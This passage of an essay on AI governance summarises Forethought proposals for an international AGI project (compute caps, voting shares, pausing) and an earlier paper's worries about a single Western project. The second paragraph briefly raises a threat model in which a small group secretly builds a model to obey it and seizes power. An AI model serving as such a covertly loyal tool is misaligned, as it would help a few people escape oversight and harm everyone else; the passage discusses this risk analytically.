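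Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a research note published in January 2026, goes further. (AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.) Nine founding countries would run the project, and member countries would allow no other training run above 10²⁷ FLOP without its approval. That threshold is only twice the size of the largest known run. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, but major decisions would need a two-thirds majority. The main attraction is that a developer with no rivals could pause for a few months at the most dangerous stage. It could also protect the weights from theft more easily. The author supports the idea only tentatively and has become more hesitant since first writing the note, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI systems safe.

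An earlier paper from the same research group, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), concludes with great uncertainty that a single project would probably do more harm than good. China might respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the weights. Rival projects can also make each other safer by examining each other's systems and publishing safety research. The greatest worry is that a small group could use a single project to seize power. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice if someone had secretly built a model to obey that group, and a takeover could be as permanent as any accident. If merging ten projects cut the yearly risk of catastrophe from 7 to 2 percent but added a 6 percent risk of such a takeover, the merger would not be worthwhile.

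The argument from catastrophic risk also concerns only who trains and controls the most dangerous models, while resilience depends on the models that banks and hospitals use every day. A government could tightly restrict the most dangerous models and still encourage variety in everyday ones. Both centralizing proposals leave some room for this. The allied project would let private developers train smaller models or build on the project's models, and Forethought suggests that companies could compete to sell adapted versions of a single project's model. That competition would keep prices down, but the products would all share the flaws of the underlying model. A hospital that wanted a dependable backup would need one of the smaller, separately trained models.
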